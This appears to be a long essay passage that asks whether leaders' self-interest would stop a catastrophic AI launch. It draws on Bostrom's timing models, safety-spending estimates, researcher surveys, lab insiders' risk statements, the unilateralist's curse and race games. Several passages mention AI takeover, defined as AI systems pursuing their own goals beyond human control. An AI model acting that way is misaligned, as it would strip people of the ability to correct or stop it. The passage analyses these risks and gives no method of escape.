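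The reasoning predates the paper. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that concern for present people favours developing advanced technology quickly, because it might save them from dying in the next century.

The 97% figure is the risk of death at which average life expectancy comes out equal, and an average doesn't show how unevenly the years are distributed. A treatment that killed 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would also raise average life expectancy, from 40 years to 42, but few people would consider it a good treatment. Bostrom treats this model of average life expectancy as a starting point, then adds discounting, the diminishing value of extra years, and the option to wait.

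### Launching now or later

The risk a selfish person would accept depends heavily on whether they can wait. A developer who would rather launch at a 20% risk of death than never launch may still prefer to wait a year if the risk would then be 15%.

A wholly selfish person might face a 20% chance of dying in a catastrophe if the launch happens now, and a 1% chance of dying from something else in the next year. Launching now gives them an 80% chance of survival. If they wait, they have to survive both the year and the launch, so their chance is 99% × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk from launching a year later. This is higher than 80% only if *p* is below about 19.2%. If we ignore discounting and the value of the year itself, waiting is therefore better for them only if it cuts the launch risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

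That should be easy to achieve if safety research is going well, since it means removing only a twenty-fifth of the danger. Younger people would need an even smaller reduction. An American in their mid-forties has roughly a 0.3% chance of dying within a year, so the delay would have to cut the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point. At 80, the chance of dying is about 5%, and the delay would have to cut the risk by more than four percentage points.

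Waiting is harder to justify when the risk is small. If the risk is 2%, the person with a 1% chance of dying should wait only if a year's work would halve it. If the risk is 1%, they should not wait even if that work would eliminate it.

If life after success is longer but no better, the two things left out of this calculation both favour waiting. The person will almost certainly enjoy the extra year, while most of the benefit of an unlimited life is far away. With a 2% discount rate, the cut in risk needed to justify a year's wait falls from 0.8 percentage points to about 0.4. At 5%, waiting is worthwhile even if the risk doesn't fall at all. But if life after success would be much better, impatience favours going ahead sooner, because every year of delay is a year without the improvement.

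Bostrom calculates the best waiting times for many combinations of assumptions. The table gives some of his results, assuming that life after success is twice as good, people discount the future at 3%, and extra years gradually lose value. Safety progress is the share of the remaining risk that each year of work removes. The figure in brackets is the remaining risk at the best time to launch.

| Safety progress per year | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
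|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days (20%) | 4.4 years (48%) | 32 years (58%) |
| 10% | 1.1 years (18%) | 8.4 years (21%) | 12.5 years (21%) |
| 50% | 2.3 years (4%) | 3.6 years (4%) | 4.2 years (4%) |

A person following this model would usually wait, which gives some support to premise 3. But they would still launch at a risk that most people would consider insane. If each year of waiting cut the risk by 10%, they would launch once it fell to about 20%. They would wait for a risk of about 4% only if each year cut it in half. The model also assumes a constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying before AI arrives. That is far too high for a healthy 45-year-old, so the model overstates the danger of a short wait for many leaders.

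Safety work may also go faster once researchers have the finished system. Bostrom therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before using it fully. In one scenario, the system is five years away, the risk is 20% today, and safety improves by 5% a year until the system exists, then much faster for about a year. The best pause in this case is about nine months. If developers could also build the system faster, the best launch date in the model would be 3.7 years earlier than planned.

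This advice depends on somebody being able to pause at the right moment, but Bostrom admits that nobody fully controls the timing. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving the work to less careful developers or turning into a permanent ban, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Jones's model originally left out the option to wait, and including it also weakens the case for accepting high risks. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases where a pause was best.

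### What a selfish person would pay for safety

Someone who would accept a 20% risk of death should still much prefer a 10% risk and be willing to pay for the reduction. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of economic output per person.

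Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much a purely selfish population should spend on AI safety. His baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a decade. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

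He also ran ten million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. On average, the right amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, mainly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If people also gave some weight to one future generation the size of the present population, the baseline estimate rose to 29.5%.

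Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, they argue that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on prevention, even without giving special weight to the far future.

These results show that self-interest gives a whole population a much stronger reason to pay for safety than it gives one person paying on everyone's behalf. Suppose a company could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point for $1 billion, and its founder owns a tenth of the shares. The founder's part of the cost is $100 million, while the benefit to an average American is worth $100,000. A selfish founder should approve the spending only if they value their own life at $10 billion or more, as some billionaires might. The same measure would be a bargain for 8 billion people at about 12 cents each, but a selfish founder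 ignores the benefit to everyone else.

Better safety techniques can make a selfish person more dangerous. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a leader who would accept at most a 29% risk of death would refuse to launch a system with a 35% chance of killing everyone. If researchers cut that chance to 25%, the leader would launch it, and the risk to humanity from that leader would rise from zero to 25%.

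### Doubts about the extra years

The high thresholds depend on a cure for ageing, which does not yet exist. A superintelligence might find one quickly, but the biology could be harder than expected, or the treatments could arrive too late for today's leaders. The person described earlier, with 25 years left and a 5% discount rate, had a threshold of 29%. If success had only a 50% chance of bringing unlimited life and otherwise changed nothing, that threshold would fall to 17%. With a 10% chance, it would fall to 4%.

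People may also value the extra years less than the simple formula assumes. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He adjusts for this using a typical figure from health economics. In his first model, the adjustment makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than the 35 times that a simple count of years gives. But the threshold falls only from 97% to 93%, because the longer life is still worth far more than the shorter one.

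A person who thinks about 70 good years are enough would accept a much lower risk of death. Bostrom argues that such people are probably thinking of old age as it is now, with its illness and loneliness, and would feel differently if they were young and healthy again. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows how much old people value the time they have, but it is less clear that they would risk that time for the chance of another thousand years.

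There may also be a safer way to get the extra years. David Wood, who runs a foundation that funds research on ageing, says he has often heard people argue that AI might kill them but ageing certainly will. He suggests in *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026) that despair about ageing makes people more tolerant of AI risk, and that progress with existing biotechnology would make them less tolerant of it. His foundation is testing combinations of treatments on middle-aged mice to try to at least double the time they have left. A first trial of four treatments fell short of that goal, though the treatments' effects added up.

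Wood was asking for donations, and he offers no data on how many developers think this way. But the models support his reasoning. Bostrom calculates that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years for a safer AI than they now lose by waiting ten. Better medicine raises U0 in the threshold, so a person has more to lose and should accept less risk.

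### Children and everyone else

Concern for their families should make leaders more cautious, because the people they care about most are often younger than they are. If a leader with 25 years left cared equally about their own life and that of a child with 60 years left, their threshold would be the average of the thresholds for each life. At a 5% discount rate, that is 17%, compared with 29% for the leader alone. With two such children, it would be 13%.

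Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out across the population, because people also love their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait. That is plausible for the population, but less so for leaders in their fifties and sixties, many of whom have children and no living parents.

Some people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know is dead. Commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that counting good years leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a small chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

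A defender of the paper replied that people show little concern for the distant future in how they save, vote or have children. Bostrom said he did not consider this the only correct moral view, but thought it was worth working out what one part of a more complicated ethics would imply. People can care less about future people than about themselves and still care whether there are any, so even a mild wish for humanity to survive should lower the risk of death a person would accept.

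A different objection is that the gamble is imposed on people who did not consent to it. Whoever launches a superintelligence decides for 8 billion people, unlike a heart patient, who decides only about their own operation. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

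Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the research. But Häggström's objection offers no reassurance to anyone relying on the selfishness of elites to prevent a catastrophe, because a selfish person has no reason to ask for consent. A selfish leader willing to accept a risk of up to 29% would go ahead at 15%, even if nearly everyone under 40 would refuse.

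### Miller's racehorse

An investor may have less reason for caution than any of these people. *Elites and AI* quotes an analogy from the economist James Miller's book *Singularity Rising* that explains why. A gambler thinks a racehorse's chances are too poor to justify a bet, then learns that the world will end if the horse loses. It now makes sense to bet everything on the horse, because the bet "will either pay off or become irrelevant".

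Suppose the horse has a 10% chance of winning and pays $5 for every $1 bet. In an ordinary race, a $1 bet returns 50 cents on average, so it is a bad bet. But if the world ends whenever the horse loses, the gambler's savings will then be worthless whether or not they bet. Money matters only if the horse wins, and in that case the bet turns $1 into $5.

Miller concluded that the danger of superhuman AI makes private companies more likely to build it. Investors usually avoid a project that will probably fail, because they would lose money they could have spent on something else. If failure means extinction, there is nothing else to spend it on, so the risk of that kind of failure doesn't lower what they will pay for the shares.

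The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, without explaining why. One problem is that most companies that fail go bankrupt without causing extinction. Take a project with a 10% chance of success, an 80% chance of bankruptcy and a 10% chance of extinction. If the investor ignores extinction, the chance of success rises only from 10% to 11%, and a fivefold payoff is still not worth it. If the chance of bankruptcy is instead 10% and the chance of extinction 80%, ignoring extinction raises the chance of success to 50%, and the same investment looks excellent. The argument therefore works only when extinction accounts for a large share of the risk of failure. It also leaves out the option of spending the money before the race is over, which would appeal to a selfish person who thought the world might end in five years.

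Betting doesn't change the risk of death for Miller's gambler, because the horse runs whether or not they bet. Anyone who decides whether the race takes place also has to count the outcomes in which they die, because they would have lived without the race. The risk threshold describes this person's decision.

Most real investors are somewhere in between, but much closer to the gambler. Suppose buying some shares raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, which would be a lot for one small investor. A purely selfish investor who valued their own life at $10 million would accept that risk for any profit above $10. A chief executive who could cancel the project might change the chance of extinction by several percentage points, and so has a far stronger selfish reason to be careful, unless a rival would build the same system anyway.

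## Do the people in charge judge the danger correctly?

A chief executive who is able and willing to stop a catastrophe must still foresee it. Suppose a chief executive would accept at most a 29% risk of death, and the company's next system has a 40% chance of killing everyone. If they believe the chance is 5%, they will launch it. So self-interest is little protection unless the powerful also recognise the danger in time (premise 4).

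Estimates of the danger differ so widely that many must be badly wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports estimates from individual researchers ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, since one person may be estimating the chance of extinction and another the chance that humans permanently lose control. But people also disagree enormously when they answer the same question.

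### What AI researchers have said

The most often quoted survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is now three years old. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then assigned probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

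Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the wording, 41% to 51% put the chance at 10% or more.

These numbers are much less precise than they look. When asked about every way that AI might cause such an outcome, 47% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The share was 51% for a narrower question that counted only cases where humans fail to control AI, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely. Different people answered each question, so that gap may be chance. The answers about timing are harder to explain. In the researchers' combined forecast, machines have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but don't reach a 50% chance of being able to do every job until 2116, even though a job is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues warn that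 their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no special skill at forecasting.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects other complaints about the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Others pointed out that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from funders who worry about AI risk. Katja Grace, who led it, replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider the danger real, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments that it isn't.

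About 20,000 researchers received an invitation, and roughly one in seven answered. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would overstate how many are worried. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it tried to prevent this by obscuring the topic in the invitation, paying respondents and sending many reminders. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* noted that the largest differences in response rate between known groups, such as junior and senior authors, were about 1.5 to 1. If worried and unworried researchers differed by that much, a reported 40% could mean a true share of about 30% or 50%. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true share would still be about 18%.

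Self-selection can distort survey results far more when nobody tries to control it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard talk a version of one of Grace's questions. Before the talk, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers.

A later survey seems to contradict the first. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes how a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named a threat to human existence. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

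The 3% figure shows that few researchers have extinction on their minds, but it doesn't show that they consider it very unlikely. Somebody who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and is nearly certain to spread lies may well name the lies. The 2023 respondents also put false information first when Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern.

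### What the people building AI say

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called their safety work inadequate rather than fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

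Coxon also wrote that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI, publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, which was his personal estimate and not the company's forecast. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He called the risk from existing models low and, as GDN Online noted, did not explain how extinction would happen.

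Some leaders of AI companies had already said the danger was serious. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Dario Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and that Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

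Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September but said he was speaking as a private citizen, gave the most alarming recent estimates. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in Toronto in November he called the chance of an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) covers an interview he gave a week later. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and humans can no longer stop them, which he thinks would probably kill many people.

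The table compares these figures with those from a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite. The study's participants included superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same study | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
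| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Not stated | 5% (median) |
| Musk | AI catastrophe | Not stated | Up to 20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, with development at full speed | Within three years | About 50% |

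The rows are not strictly comparable, and none of the figures is a measurement. Still, several of the people in charge rate the danger higher than the typical researcher did in 2023, so the leaders of at least some companies have thought about the danger and are not complacent about it.

Premise 4 requires leaders to recognise when a particular system is dangerous, and they could fail to do so even if they believe that AI in general is dangerous. They decide whether to launch one model at a time, and each may seem only slightly riskier than the last. Twenty launches that each carry a 1% risk add up to an 18% risk, so a leader could sincerely tell a journalist that the overall danger is about one in five and still approve every launch in good faith.

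### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most leaders judge the danger correctly, one who doesn't might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) study situations where any one of several people can act without the others' agreement. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphates into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for everybody. Whoever acts is the one with the most favourable estimate, and in a large group that estimate is usually too optimistic.

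Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless. Each person estimates a project's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The chance that somebody goes ahead with a harmful project follows the same formula as the chance that somebody tries to destroy the world, except that *p* is now each person's chance of an honest mistake.

Suppose ten developers could each launch a system that would cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one launches is about 65%, even though each developer is right 90% of the time. With three developers, the chance of a launch would be about 27%.

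The result changes completely if they have to decide together.

| Who has to judge the system safe | Chance of a catastrophic launch |
|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 65% |
| Any two | 26% |
| Any three | 7% |
| One developer chosen in advance to decide for all | 10% |
| A majority | 0.015% |

Sharing evidence helps even more than voting, because a vote ignores how strongly each developer leans. If the errors follow a normal distribution, as Bostrom and colleagues assume, and the ten developers act on the average of their estimates, they will make the wrong decision about once in 40,000 cases.

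These tiny probabilities depend on the errors being independent, which they wouldn't be if every company used the same safety test. If there is a 5% chance that the test misleads all ten companies at once, and private mistakes bring each company's total error rate back to 10%, the chance that at least one of them launches falls from 65% to about 45%, because their mistakes now tend to coincide. But the chance that a majority goes wrong rises from 0.015% to about 5%. Joint decisions therefore protect against a company's mistake only when most of the others don't share it.

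Misjudgments can also block safe systems. If a launch needed all ten developers to agree, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, at least one would block it 65% of the time. A majority vote largely avoids both mistaken launches and mistaken vetoes, but a company that intends to launch anyway can ignore it.

A developer who can't talk to the others can still ask why nobody else has gone ahead. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their own estimate is at least one standard deviation better than break-even. A selfish leader has as much reason to make this correction as a kind one, since a catastrophe caused by their optimism would kill them too. But to make it, a leader has to suspect that their own estimate might be the mistaken one.

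*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support this much caution, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record is awkward for their argument. Galileo, for example, would have done badly under majority rule. As a counterexample, they mention Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and said that they could do little harm. Mavericks may well have done more good than harm overall. But humanity survived the harmful ones and could learn from them, which it couldn't do after an extinction.

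### Reasons to believe what pays

The model also assumes that people are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Developers who profit from going ahead may lean towards optimism, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. If all ten developers were too optimistic by a modest half a standard deviation, each one's chance of wrongly judging the system safe would rise from 10% to about 22%. The chance that at least one launches would rise from 65% to 91%, and a majority would misjudge the system about 1% of the time, roughly 67 times as often as before.

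There is plenty of evidence that developers have the motive. The journalist Jasmine Sun spent months interviewing researchers at the leading companies off the record. She told the podcast host Qureshi that many expect mass job losses and some think their technology might kill everyone, but they keep building it. Their reasons included optimism about what AI could do for people, a belief that the technology is coming anyway, and a plainly financial wish to secure their own future before everybody else falls into a "permanent underclass".

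It is much harder to show that the motive distorts anyone's estimate of the risk. Bankers before 2008 misjudged loans that were making them rich, but the evidence about AI developers is mixed. In the London survey, the share who worried most about extinction was the same in industry as in universities, although people in industry have more money at stake. Anthropic's staff, who own stock in the company, have given estimates well above the 2023 median.

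Axios reports that critics suspect the public numbers are hype meant to raise valuations, as Wilkins did in Lin's case, and reflect a wish for regulation that would protect the leading firms. If so, self-interest pushes the numbers up, and they are weak evidence of private belief. This explanation does not easily fit Coxon's case. Mills reported that Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

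Someone can be honest about the danger of AI and still, perhaps through motivated reasoning, be too ready to think that their own company is the careful one or that their own job makes things better. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no solution and that it was trying its best. Both may be true, but an employee would need to believe the second in order to stay.

### Who ends up doing the work

Developers are not a random sample of people who understand AI, because those who think the work is too dangerous can refuse to do it, or leave as Coxon did. Suppose 40 out of 100 qualified people are very worried, and the worried are half as likely to take a job building advanced AI. The worried would make up only 25% of the staff, even if nobody changed their mind.

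Sun describes one way this might happen. "Doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley, and she thinks the label steers impressionable young people away from careful work and towards building something disruptive. Bostrom and colleagues point out a similar effect among organisations. Some could have acquired a dangerous ability but didn't, because they judged the project a bad idea. A vote among those able to go ahead therefore leaves out many that would have voted no.

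However, the evidence doesn't suggest that the least worried people have risen to the top. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one person's impression, probably of Anthropic, which attracts people who worry about AI. In the 2023 survey, seniority made little difference to how worried people were. Sun also thinks technical safety research suffers less from the stigma, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the danger.

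The companies may instead be selecting people who can tolerate the risk. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about how dangerous the technology is, yet one resigned and the other stayed. If that pattern is common, the remaining staff will know about the danger but be unusually willing to accept it. This would leave premise 4 largely intact but make premise 3, that a selfish person would refuse the risk, less likely to be true.

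### The case that the danger is overstated

If the danger is small, leaders who play it down are judging it correctly and have good reason to proceed. Many researchers lean this way. In 2023, 55% of researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. When asked what would make them optimistic about humanity's future, 39% of respondents chose faster progress and 35% chose slower progress.

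The best evidence that the danger is low is the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI kills everyone, because superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions. A purely selfish middle-aged leader who believed that estimate would have no reason to delay AI, since their chance of dying in an ordinary year is about the same. But a 0.38% chance still means 30 million deaths on average, which should matter to anyone who isn't purely selfish.

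Sceptics also doubt that the feared technology is on its way. The Next Web reports that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero because they don't think the field is heading towards that kind of capability. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

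That engineer was too early, but experts as a group have erred in the other direction. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060, and in the 2023 survey that date was 2047. In November 2026 Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. The superforecasters' estimates predate all of this, so they are a poor guide to what well-informed people should think now.

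Dietterich's criticism has held up better. He wanted researchers to analyse each risk carefully instead of guessing, and most of the figures people cite are still guesses. But this is true of the low estimates as well as the high ones, so a leader who proceeds because nobody has proved the danger is also relying on a guess.

### Whether warning signs will come in time

People can correct a wrong estimate if the evidence arrives early enough. The hopeful argument that Muehlhauser wrote down in 2013 depended on this. Christiano also relied on it that year when he expected people to get early warning and practice on easier problems.

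Some policymakers and researchers have changed their views. Sun found policymakers in Washington dismissive of AI when she visited in February 2026, but scrambling for ideas when she returned in March. In June the White House invoked national security authority to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide, which shows that a government can act quickly when it believes there is a danger. Both models returned on 1 July. In 2023, 35% of researchers surveyed preferred slower progress. In a 2026 survey reported by Sandle, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the questions were different.

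Faster progress doesn't always make people more worried, though. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years closer, but the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Similarly, Muehlhauser observed in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* that many people who once believed AI was close had not taken safety very seriously.

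A run of safe launches can also mislead leaders. Suppose a leader thinks AI is as likely to be safe at every level of ability as to become deadly above some level nobody has reached. Every launch so far would have gone well in either case. Fifty safe launches should therefore not change the leader's estimate, but most people would probably find them reassuring.

Christiano's change of mind is a good test of the hopeful view, because he was one of its ablest defenders. The 2013 passages that *Elites and AI* quotes give no probability, so we can't tell how much his view has changed. But he now thinks the warning signs have appeared without the solutions. He said in Toronto that the field had recently seen roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad were to happen". *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he thinks no single current approach has a better than even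 chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

There is also much less time to correct mistakes than he had hoped. He thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. He expects the companies to need at least months, and possibly six to twelve, just to secure their systems against theft, so he wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until those systems are secure.

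Christiano told Patel that such a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with him about it, but admitted that his view is not widely held. If he is right, the main obstacle to that pause is what people at two companies believe. Coxon would say that many of them already believe enough, but keep going because they think a competitor won't stop.

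## Can rivals who all fear catastrophe still race towards it?

A company that expects its competitors to keep developing a technology may do the same, even if everyone who works there knows how dangerous it is. In a race, each developer gains by moving faster, although speed raises the danger for all. Developers can therefore race even when they all judge the risk correctly and fear it, whereas in the unilateralist's curse somebody goes ahead because they misjudge the risk. Premise 5 holds only if the powerful can find a way to stop together.

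The economist James Miller also described this problem for rival states, in a passage that *Elites and AI* quotes. He imagines that the American and Chinese militaries both want superhuman AI and can each develop it slowly or quickly. Going slowly makes the AI less likely to destroy humanity. But if the Americans know that the Chinese will go slowly, they may accept some extra risk of destroying the world for a much better chance of being first. If they think the Chinese will hurry, they will want to hurry too. Being first is enormously valuable because the first country to build an obedient superhuman AI could shut down its rivals' projects.

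Miller calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither acted selfishly.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each value winning at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and losing safely to the other at 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both go slowly, 15% if one hurries and 25% if both do. A developer who hurries alone wins 90% of the time. If both go slowly or both hurry, each is equally likely to win.

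If both developers go slowly, they have a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and each then has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.2. That averages 0.6, so each can expect 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. If only one hurries, that developer can expect 0.85 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.78, and the slow one can expect 0.85 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.24. If both hurry, each can expect 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

| Value to you | Rival goes slowly | Rival hurries |
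|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| You hurry | 0.78 | 0.45 |

Each rival does better by hurrying, whether the other hurries or goes slowly, so both hurry. They are then five times as likely to die as if both had gone slowly, and neither is more likely to win.

Now suppose that losing is worth 0.8, and leave everything else the same.

| Value to you | Rival goes slowly | Rival hurries |
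|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| You hurry | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Going slowly is now better whatever the rival does. The catastrophe is as likely and as bad as before, but the developers mind losing less. Fear of the rival's victory drives the race, so in this game the developers switch from hurrying to going slowly when the value of losing rises above about 0.74.

More danger would also slow them down, but the increase would have to be large. If losing is again worth 0.2, a developer facing a slow rival should hurry unless doing so raises the risk of catastrophe above 38%. Even then, both might still hurry. If the risk were 40% when one hurries and 60% when both do, each developer would want to do whatever the other did. Both going slowly would be stable, and so would both hurrying, so the outcome would depend on what each expected the other to do.

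The risk of catastrophe doesn't deter a developer who can't change it. Suppose the risk is the same whether one developer hurries or both do. A developer who is sure that the rival will hurry faces that risk either way, so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race just as they would without the risk, however large the shared catastrophe is.

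### How bad is it to lose?

A purely selfish person should often mind losing less than a patriot or an idealist does. If the main prize is a cure for ageing, someone whose rival wins safely might still be able to buy it. Losing might then be worth 0.9 times as much to them as winning, so they should go slowly. The people with the strongest reason to race are those who think the other side would enslave them, or who badly want to be in charge. A developer who believes only their own company is careful also has a reason to race, because they expect a rival's victory to end in catastrophe.

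Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue against the view that a country, usually the United States, should race to AGI in its own national interest. Among other things, they question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Racing makes much less sense if the loser would be only a few months behind and somewhat worse off.

Agreements can also change what winning and losing are worth. In the first game above, an enforceable penalty of a little over 0.21 for hurrying would be enough to make both developers go slowly. So would a promise that the winner will give the loser 0.32 of the prize, leaving the winner with 0.68 and the loser with 0.52. Neither developer loses anything on average from the second arrangement, because neither knows who will win. But a winner with a superintelligence might be able to break the promise, and a developer who foresees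 this will not slow down because of the promise.

### Racing to the precipice

The worked game allows only two speeds, but in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each team can choose any level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

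A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Everyone in this model wants to avoid a disaster, and each team takes the precautions that serve it best given what the others do. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2. At that value, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as closing half the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest.

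| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and in this table so do more teams. The surprising part is that information does too.

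When nobody knows how capable any team is, a small cut in safety is not worth the risk. It slightly improves a team's chance of winning, but makes disaster more likely in all the cases where the team would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, because it was unlikely to win without cutting safety. So weak teams take the risk, and the danger is greatest when all the teams happen to be weak.

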